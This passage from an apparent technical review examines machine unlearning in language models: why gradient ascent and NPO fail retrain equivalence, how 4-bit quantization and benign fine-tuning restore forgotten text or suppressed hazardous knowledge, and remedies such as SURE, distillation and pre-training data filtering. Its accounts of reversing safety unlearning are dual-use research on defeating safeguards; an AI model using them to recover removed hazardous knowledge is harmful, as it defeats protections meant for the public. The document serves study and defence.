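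If the forget set is drawn at random, test accuracy is a rough guide to how well a retrained model should do on it, because that model has never seen those examples. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues bound the probability that the two accuracies differ by more than a given amount. For 1,000 random examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. If test accuracy is 90% and an unlearned model scores 20% on such a forget set, it almost certainly does not behave like a retrained one.

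An unlearned model also shows a trace of the deletion if it gives the deleted text a much lower likelihood than the retrained model does. Fan and colleagues tested this on the news half of MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. One MUSE score compares how well an attacker can identify forget-set text using the unlearned model with how well the same attack works on the retrained model, so zero is ideal. The original model scored −98.7 because it gave the forget-set articles unusually high likelihoods. NPO scored 108.9 and SimNPO 72.9 because they had made those likelihoods unusually low. NPO passed Tiwary and colleagues' test for hiding the deletion, but their attacker judged written answers on TOFU, where a low probability is harder to detect.

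Pushing forget-set accuracy far below that of retrained models also rules out a tight certificate, because of the second inequality. If retrained models answer 20% of the forget-set questions correctly on average and a provider requires 0.1%, epsilon must be at least 5.3 when delta is zero. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives the general form of this conflict between a target error and epsilon.

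Retraining can also teach a model something new, which suppression would not obviously do. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts every label. A more complicated pattern predicts the right label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set, and the two effects cancel, so a model trained on all the data uses only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, which can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, learns the complicated pattern and eventually relies on it almost entirely. Gradient ascent reaches the same balance between shortcut and pattern here, but Dolgova and colleagues prove that it can take nearly as long as retraining.

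### The practical case for these methods

Plain gradient ascent and NPO process only the forget set, so the compute they need does not grow with the size of the original training data. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments on two A100 GPUs, using a 7-billion-weight model. To make it forget 20 authors, they trained it for ten passes through 400 question-and-answer pairs. The methods work on existing models, including those whose developers kept no record of training, and anyone who can download a model's weights can use these methods on it. The variants with a retain term also need some retained data, but in practice they often have to use only a sample.

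Gradient ascent and preference-based unlearning also suit some purposes well. If a company only wants its chatbot to stop reciting a song lyric, it makes sense to lower the likelihood of that lyric, as long as nobody rounds the weights or trains them further, since either can bring the text back. NPO with a retain loss does this with less damage to the model than gradient ascent. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, it produced fluent but incorrect answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions.

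Unlearning can save less compute when the retain term has to repair damage to the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each method and setting. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. For one forget set with 0.2% of the data, some runs of ascent with retain-set descent improved forgetting without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much compute as retraining.

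### The order of training

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then mathematics or safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He, Goyal and Arora show that the order of the stages can determine whether unlearning works. They consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

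Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. Each stage takes a dataset of inputs X and answers y and chooses the weights θ that minimize

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

The first term is the total squared error. The second, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights near θ_prev, their values at the end of the previous stage, and μ sets the strength of this penalty. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Both start with all weights at zero.

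A version with one weight shows what goes wrong. Suppose A and B are single examples with input 1, the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B, and μ is 1. Each stage then moves the weight halfway to the answer. Training on A and then B moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then moves it to 0.5. If B is the forget set, the retrained reference is 0.5 for both models, because only A remains.

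Gradient ascent on B multiplies the weight by 1 + 2η at each step, or by 1.1 if η is 0.05. Seven steps take the first model's weight from 0.25 to 0.49, close to the correct value of 0.5. The second model's weight is already 0.5, and the same seven steps take it to 0.97. A developer who has the final weights and the forget set, but not the order of training, cannot know whether to take seven steps or none.

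The general proof subtracts one model's update from the other's. The forget-set answers appear in both updates and cancel, which leaves

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX) Δ_(t−1),

where Δ_t is the difference between the two models' weights after t steps, X now holds the k forget-set inputs, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of weights unchanged. Any part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget-set inputs grows by a constant factor or more at each step, and the rest stays as it was. Yu and colleagues prove that with randomly drawn, continuous data, the growing part is present with probability one. From some step onwards, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on a large enough test set is at least c(1 + ρ)^(2t), for some positive c and ρ. Two models that drift arbitrarily far apart cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

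The two models might have different retrained references, because the order of the stages is part of the training procedure. Even so, gradient ascent can't keep both models close to their references in the long run, since the gap between the references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. The exponential rate of that growth depends on the squared error, whose slope increases with the size of the mistake. Language models use the logarithmic loss, whose slope with respect to a model's scores is bounded, so the theorem does not predict how quickly unlearned language models diverge.

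Yu and colleagues therefore tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept their order. The design is clean because retraining without the refusals follows the same procedure in all four cases. They then applied one pass of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO on the refusals to each model.

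The results depended heavily on the order. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the effect of gradient ascent on accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 22. With NPO the range was similar, from a gain of 3 or 4 points to a loss of 23 or 24. The 13-billion-weight Llama model's results also varied by more than 20 points across the four orders. Some pairs of smaller Llama models made almost identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the larger models, so part of the variation could be chance. They repeated the test with four random seeds only on the smallest Qwen model, where the differences between orders were clear in the first few steps.

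Refusals were usually hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal and 20 rewordings of it by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training, but by 2.9 when they came last.

The order of training also affected whether forgetting extended beyond the exact wording targeted. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests, two that agreed and one that refused, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the agreeing responses. This made both agreeing responses less likely in two of the orders, but only the targeted one less likely in the other four.

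Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local methods that don't know the training history. It does not apply to methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during the original training, or come with a certificate based on greater access to the data or model.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) identifies a related obstacle. Training may discard information needed to work out the retrained result. Suppose a model consists only of the largest number in a dataset. If the owner of that number asks for its deletion, the correct new model is the second-largest number. That number is in the retain set, and it can't be calculated from the old model and the forget set because both contain only the largest number.

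## Why does quantization restore forgotten text?

Gradient ascent and NPO usually change each weight very little, and rounding to 4 bits cancels most of those changes. The rounded model ends up with nearly the same weights as a rounded copy of the original, which still knows the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, exposed the problem in October 2024. (They are a different group from the one that proposed NPO.)

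Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on both halves of the MUSE benchmark. In the books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them. The news half uses BBC articles. They ran each method in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with the KL penalty. They then rounded the weights, with no further training. The table gives the verbatim scores for the books, which measure how closely a model reproduces the rest of a passage from the novels when given its opening. A perfect copy scores 100.

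| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

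At full precision, a model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL penalty kept 13% of the original model's score. When both were rounded to 4 bits, it kept 89%. Before rounding, it scored within two points of the retrained model, so it would have passed a test at full precision, but after rounding the gap was 62 points. Across the methods with a retain term, Zhang and colleagues reported that an average of 21% of the target knowledge remained at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

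Rounding to 8 bits changed no unlearned model's verbatim score by more than 1.2 points on either dataset. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use sample texts to limit the damage from rounding, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding. On the news articles, the score of the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL penalty rose from 14.1 to 33.8 with plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. The original model scored 34.2 after rounding.

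Plain gradient ascent stayed at zero only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on retain-set questions. In the other cases, rounding reversed both the damage and the forgetting. The news model with the KL penalty improved from 23.1 to 45.8 on retain-set questions, even though the same rounding lowered the original model's score from 55.2 to 48.2.

### The arithmetic of rounding

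Plain rounding to N bits divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 2^(N−1) to get a step size s. Each weight then moves to the nearest multiple of s, so all weights within s/2 of the same multiple become the same number.

Suppose unlearning moves a weight by a small amount m. Its rounded value changes only if the weight crosses the edge of its rounding interval, which has width s. If the weight is equally likely to start anywhere in the interval, the chance that it crosses is m/s when m is less than s. A move of s or more always changes the rounded value.

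In a group whose largest weight is 0.2, the rounding step is 0.2/8 = 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.2/128, or about 0.0016, at 8 bits. If unlearning moves every weight by 0.001, about 4% of the rounded weights change at 4 bits and about 64% at 8 bits.

Real updates are often much smaller than this. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared a 7-billion-weight model before and after gradient ascent with retain training on the news articles. The average weight had moved by about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed at all. When they rounded each weight matrix with its own step size, 99.94% of the rounded weights were the same in both models at 4 bits, and 99.00% at 8 bits. So about 17 times as many rounded weights differed at 8 bits as at 4 bits, close to the factor of 16 that the formula predicts.

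Developers keep the updates small to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that three unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training of Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model used a peak rate of 0.0003. The retain term also limits how far the weights move. A developer who tunes a method for the least damage at full precision therefore chooses the kind of update that 4-bit rounding is most likely to remove.

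### Why the remaining changes are not enough

This explanation is incomplete, because rounding does not shrink the update on average. A weight that crosses a rounding boundary jumps by a whole step. If unlearning moves 1,000 weights by 0.001 in the same direction, about 40 of them jump by 0.025 at 4 bits, and the total movement is still about 1. Rounding replaces many small moves with a few large ones in more or less arbitrary places. The explanation also fits poorly with results at 8 bits. Mishra and Mehreen found 99% of the rounded weights unchanged at that precision, yet forgetting survived it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

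Forgetting must therefore depend more on the exact pattern of small weight changes than the original knowledge does. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow basin, where the forgetting objective is low but rises steeply if the weights move in almost any direction. Near the bottom of the basin, an error of size e in one weight raises the objective by about ½he², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the basin bends. Rounding errors are about 16 times larger at 4 bits than at 8, so the increase is about 256 times larger. When Wang and colleagues plotted both objectives around one unlearned news model, the forgetting objective was much steeper than the retain objective.

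Abilities came back too, which a narrow basin alone would not explain, because random errors seldom repair a model. The arithmetic of rounding fits this recovery better. Nearly all the weights round to the same values as the original model's, and the few that differ no longer form the pattern that suppressed the text.

Experiments with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, fit either account. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran NPO with several optimizers. The models scored similarly at full precision, but after 4-bit rounding, those trained with Adam, the usual choice, regained more text than those trained with 1-bit Adam. 1-bit Adam keeps only the direction of each weight's change, and Lang and colleagues attribute the difference to its reaching basins that are harder to disturb. But it also moves every weight by the full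 learning rate at each step, so the weights may simply have moved further.

Rounding does not always bring forgotten text back. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained their own versions of the same methods on MUSE. On the MUSE books data, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored zero for verbatim text both before and after 4-bit rounding. NPO with retain training, which had not forgotten much before rounding, fell from 54.6 to 41.2. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding lowered text-overlap scores for many of its 150 unlearned models. Whether forgotten text returns seems to depend heavily on the training settings, so it is hard to predict from the method alone.

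### Rounding a certified model

Rounding does not weaken a certified model's guarantee. The closure proof covers it, so a rounded certified model is as close to a rounded reference model as the two were before, no matter how close the certified model's weights are to the edges of the rounding intervals.

The proof also covers GPTQ and AWQ, provided their sample texts do not come from the forget set. Zhang and colleagues note that these texts are usually general, such as Wikipedia articles.

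In MUSE, rounding lowered the verbatim scores of the retrained reference models from 14.3 to 13.6 on the books and from 20.8 to 18.5 on the news. These models had no earlier memory of the text, so rounding had nothing to bring back. MUSE has only one retrained model for each dataset, and none of its unlearned models had a certificate, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without testing it. Rounding also lowered the retrained books model's score on retain-set questions from 74.5 to 62.0, and a certificate permits a similar loss in the unlearned model.

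### Making heuristic forgetting survive rounding

The direct remedy is to move the weights further. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate about tenfold but updates only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradients. On the books data at 4-bit precision, SURE cut the verbatim score from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and from 70.9 to 16.1 for NPO with the same penalty. Both results are close to the 13.6 of the retrained model after rounding. But scores on retain-set questions fell from about 51 to 35, and Zhang and colleagues found the method very sensitive to its settings.

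Abitante and colleagues concentrate the update in low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product they add to the frozen original weights before rounding. Adapters can be trained at much higher learning rates. On the books, NPO with retain training had a 4-bit verbatim score of 20.3 with adapters and 41.2 without, and its score on retain-set questions rose from 50.2 to 58.1 with adapters. On the news articles, adapters worsened the 4-bit verbatim score from 23.9 to 37.8. Their models without adapters had not regained text after rounding, so these results are better evidence that adapters strengthen forgetting on the books than that they protect against recovery.

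Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty unless the model's raw output scores on the forget set differ from the original's by a fixed margin. Their results on the news articles do not support their claim that it is robust to 4-bit rounding. At 4 bits, verbatim scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 with the penalty, depending on its settings, compared with 24.4 without it and 36.2 for the original model. Thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs, but they assume that such a change requires large changes in the weights.

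Forgetting by margin self-correction largely survives rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes the method, which reduces the model's preference for each forgotten token over its most likely alternatives and stops once that preference is small at enough positions. At 4 bits, the verbatim score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on the news and stayed at 0.9 on the books, where SimNPO's score rose from 0 to 71.3. However, margin self-correction's score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Its verbatim scores are also far below those of the rounded retrained models, 20.1 on the news and 14.0 on the books, so the model still does not behave like a retrained one.

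Wang and colleagues instead prepare the model for rounding during unlearning. They compute the forget loss using rounded copies of the weights to which forgetting is especially sensitive, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table compares 4-bit results on the news articles, with gradient ascent and a KL penalty as the starting method.

| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim text | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
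|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| No protection | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies bring the forgetting scores close to those of the retrained model, and Wang and colleagues' method loses less performance on the retained articles. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge. It also reports no consistent recovery of that knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the model loses some ability at 4 bits.

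These results are useful to a developer who plans to release a 4-bit model, and *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared benchmark, recommends stress tests of this kind as a final check before release. However, the results only cover quantization. An update large enough to survive rounding may still be easy to reverse with further training, which moves the weights in directions set by new data. Even a different 4-bit method can weaken the protection. Wang and colleagues measured a verbatim score for gradient ascent with a KL penalty of 22.2 with the quantizer used in their main experiments, 23.5 with GPTQ and 26.0 with AWQ.

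## Why does fine-tuning on other data restore forgotten facts?

Heuristic unlearning often makes a fact harder for the model to produce without removing it from the weights. Fine-tuning on other data can undo this suppression and restore the fact, even if the data never mentions it. Researchers have demonstrated this many times since 2024, but some of their experiments are better evidence than others.

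### Two experiments that look alike

**Benign relearning** is the return of forgotten content after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an unlearned Delphi-2M on its own patients' data, and the model then predicts the withdrawn volunteer's diagnoses again. The hospital's data did not contain those diagnoses, so unless they were easy to guess, they must still have been in the weights. Recovering them by fine-tuning on the volunteer's own history would show little, because a model that had never used the history could have learned them from the same fine-tuning. Only the hospital's fine-tuning counts as post-processing.

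Training on the forgotten content itself can quickly make it probable again. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited in four ways to suppress a secret. After one to three training steps on the secret, every version gave it a probability above 90%. But we can conclude little from the number of steps without knowing how many a model that had never seen the secret would need.

The right control is therefore a retrained model that receives the same fine-tuning. This comparison is useful even if the fine-tuning data include the forget set. The retrained model has then also been trained on the volunteer's history, but the inequalities in the closure proof still hold, so a certified model would relearn the history about as quickly as the retrained model would. If an unlearned model consistently relearns much faster than retrained models do, it must still contain something from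 the original training.

Many studies fine-tune the model on one part of the forget set and test it on the rest. After the same fine-tuning, a model retrained without the forget set would still never have been trained on the second part. The test is fair as long as the second part can't be inferred from the first.

### The first experiments

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (June 2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues described benign relearning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on Harry Potter text, made it forget the text, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". But Llama 2 had almost certainly read about Hermione before the experiment, so a model retrained without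 the original fine-tuning text might also have known the answer.

Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten authors, then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten questions and answers. They chose one book by each author and left out every question and answer that mentioned it. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but recovery became harder as the unlearning went on. They also checked that the fine-tuning text alone was not enough to reveal the titles.

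A simpler experiment suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". After making it unlearn the lists, they fine-tuned it on only the part of each list up to "Anthony". The model became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony", although no fine-tuning example contained "Mark". After 17 steps of fine-tuning, it produced the pair in 100% of tests if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left much of the association between them intact.

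Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a stricter test from facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. Learning some of these facts should not teach a model the others. They split each collection of facts into five groups of 157 and made an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model forget all five. They then fine-tuned it on four groups and tested it on the fifth with multiple-choice questions.

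The study compared three methods: gradient ascent with retain training, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations when it reads forget-set text. Recovery was measured by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in the model's original training, recovery was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%, which is still 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

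The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still allowed high recovery, but the other two methods kept it below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same recovery fine-tuning, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU also teach the model its facts by fine-tuning, so this result, though from only one dataset, suggests that a method that works on TOFU may not work on facts from a model's original training.

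Fine-tuning on unrelated data gives less consistent results. Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that it could almost completely restore performance after RMU and another method. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text regained some accuracy but remained well below their original level.

### Similar wording matters more than a shared topic

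One explanation for benign relearning is that the fine-tuning data covers the same topic as the forgotten facts. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Fu and others, supported this view. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic.

Their main experiment used a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors, and made it forget ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, for example the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the exact full name, in this case Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data. The topical set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The syntactic set asked for full names, as the test did, but only for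 authors the model was meant to remember.

Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity to the test questions and answers was 0.23 for the topical set and 0.45 for the syntactic set.

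Fine-tuning on the syntactic set restored more names than fine-tuning on the topical set after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of fine-tuning on the syntactic set restored names, while even many steps on the topical set restored none. The pattern was the same with NPO. SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs to differ from the original's on the forget set and match them elsewhere, suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but fine-tuning on the syntactic set restored them completely.

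This evidence is stronger than it may seem, because the topical set contained the forgotten names. One of its answers gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which is almost the answer to the test question in reverse. The topical set also came from the forget set, so fine-tuning on it was not strictly post-processing. The syntactic set came entirely from the retain set. A model that had never seen the ten authors would have almost no chance of guessing their invented names from it, so the names must have survived in the weights.

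Yoon and colleagues also found two problems with BLUR's comparison of fine-tuning data of high, medium and low relevance. The sets differed in size, and BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each, so the larger sets gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of high relevance disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry himself. The similarity scores of BLUR's three Harry Potter sets were all between 0.18 and 0.19, which fits this result but does little to confirm the explanation.

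The researchers think the facts return because unlearning suppresses the wrong part of the answer. In TOFU, an answer about a name consists of a standard phrase, "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. The phrase is in every such answer, so all the forget-set examples train the model against it, while each name appears in only a few. Yoon and colleagues found that the loss rose faster on the phrase than on the names.

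The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the phrase times the probability of the name given the phrase. If unlearning lowers the first from 90% to 0.01% and the second from 95% to 60%, the whole answer's probability falls from about 86% to 0.006%, which looks like thorough forgetting. If fine-tuning on other authors' names then brings the phrase back to 90%, the whole answer returns to 54%, even if the name's probability stays at 60%. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the whole answer, so their objectives do not distinguish between suppressing the phrase and suppressing the name.

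### Shared directions in the model's activations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation based on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. The paper uses principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, in which activations vary most across the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components shared the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Fine-tuning to recover the knowledge often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes in minor components.

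Their theory treats training as approximately linear and gives the recovered share of the change in component k as

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in the second.

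The formula assumes that the fine-tuning data vary in the same dominant directions as the forget set. Repeated wording may connect the two explanations. Many examples share it, so it could plausibly account for much of the variation that Xiao and colleagues call dominant, although neither group tested this.

### Resistance through collapse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied a fixed amount of relearning to 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. It also measured how much unlearning had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights, on both the targeted text and general text.

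| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the targeted text, small change on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The three methods in the first row had removed almost no knowledge, so there was almost none to regain. Those in the last row had damaged the whole model. Gradient ascent increased the model's perplexity on general text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) about a thousandfold. Low recovery is therefore a good sign only if the model has lost the targeted knowledge and still works well on everything else. With every method that at least roughly met those conditions, the model regained some accuracy, and with RMU it regained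 27 points.

### Training for resistance

Based on their explanation, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning, so that the unlearning could not act mostly on a single phrase. This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the syntactic set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on the syntactic set no longer restored any names. The rewriting also reduced the damage to the model, but much remained. For the retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.10 to 0.41, while the retrained model in Fan and colleagues' TOFU experiment scored 0.97. Some of the resistance may therefore come from general damage. The main test also used questions in the original format, so it does not show how the model would respond to fine-tuning data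 that resembled the new wording.

Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which forces more of the change into the minor ones. They tested the method on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, using Deeb and Roger's design of fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 54.6%. When minor-component unlearning was added to RMU, the score after fine-tuning was still 53.9%. The best result came from combining it with a different unlearning loss and an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. That model scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after fine-tuning, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Without minor-component unlearning, the same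 combination went from 20.2% to 37.2%. Minor-component unlearning therefore helped, but most of the improvement over RMU depends on the other techniques.

Other methods are designed more directly to withstand later fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on forgetting, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model with many training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. With the method in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, models generally regained even more accuracy from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text than they did without it.

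Recent methods still have this weakness. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) describe a method that stops unlearning each token once the model is uncertain enough about it. The method did well on TOFU and against rephrased questions, but they acknowledge that its performance degrades when someone fine-tunes the model on the forget set. They reasonably regard this as a much stronger attack, but a retrained model would be the right comparison here too.

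### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-weight model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on the English alone to serve as the retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two gave almost the same predictions. This is about the best that any method that adjusts only a model's outputs could achieve.

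As in the earlier example of a model with two weights, matching the oracle's outputs did not make the bilingual model respond to further training as the oracle did. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, which they trained from random weights to copy the oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The results were similar when the task to forget was multiplication and division.

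This suggests a practical method of unlearning with any heuristic and then distilling the result into a fresh network. That network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that does not affect those outputs cannot pass into it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, networks distilled from models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a third method relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models themselves, and some came close to the oracle. The results were worse when the initial unlearning had removed less knowledge or done more damage.

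Training a fresh network takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0, the weights stay as they are. With α and β both at 1, the model starts again from random weights. A larger α gave more resistance but required more training to restore the model's abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to decide what to do with every document.

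Those figures come from the small models. For the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. Lee and colleagues think more distillation would help, but they lacked the resources to show it at this scale.

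Distilling a heuristically unlearned model does not prove that the forget set's influence is gone, because the model's outputs could still contain traces of it. Lee and colleagues distilled with unlabelled training data, which may include the forget set, so a provider who had to delete a volunteer's record would need to remove it from that data first.

### Models that never saw the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large-scale test of how retrained models respond to fine-tuning. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered documents related to hazardous biology out of the training data. Those models did much worse on questions about that subject, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated ones.

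O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two groups of models on harmless Wikipedia text. The first group had been trained on data with the hazardous subject filtered out, and its scores on that subject did not change. The second group had been trained on all the data and then given safeguards that disrupt the models' activations on hazardous text, and it quickly regained the knowledge. Since both groups received the same fine-tuning, the recovered knowledge must have come from the original training.

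O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This text could teach the subject from scratch, so even a model with no trace of it should learn something. But the filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

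The filtered models only approximate retrained references, because O'Brien and colleagues chose which documents to remove by subject and preferred removing too many to removing too few. The strictest filter removed more than 8% of the documents, including harmless ones that shared vocabulary with the target. A model retrained without one volunteer's history, or one newspaper's articles, would keep nearly all the related material and might learn the missing facts from it much faster.

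## Can enough tests replace a proof?

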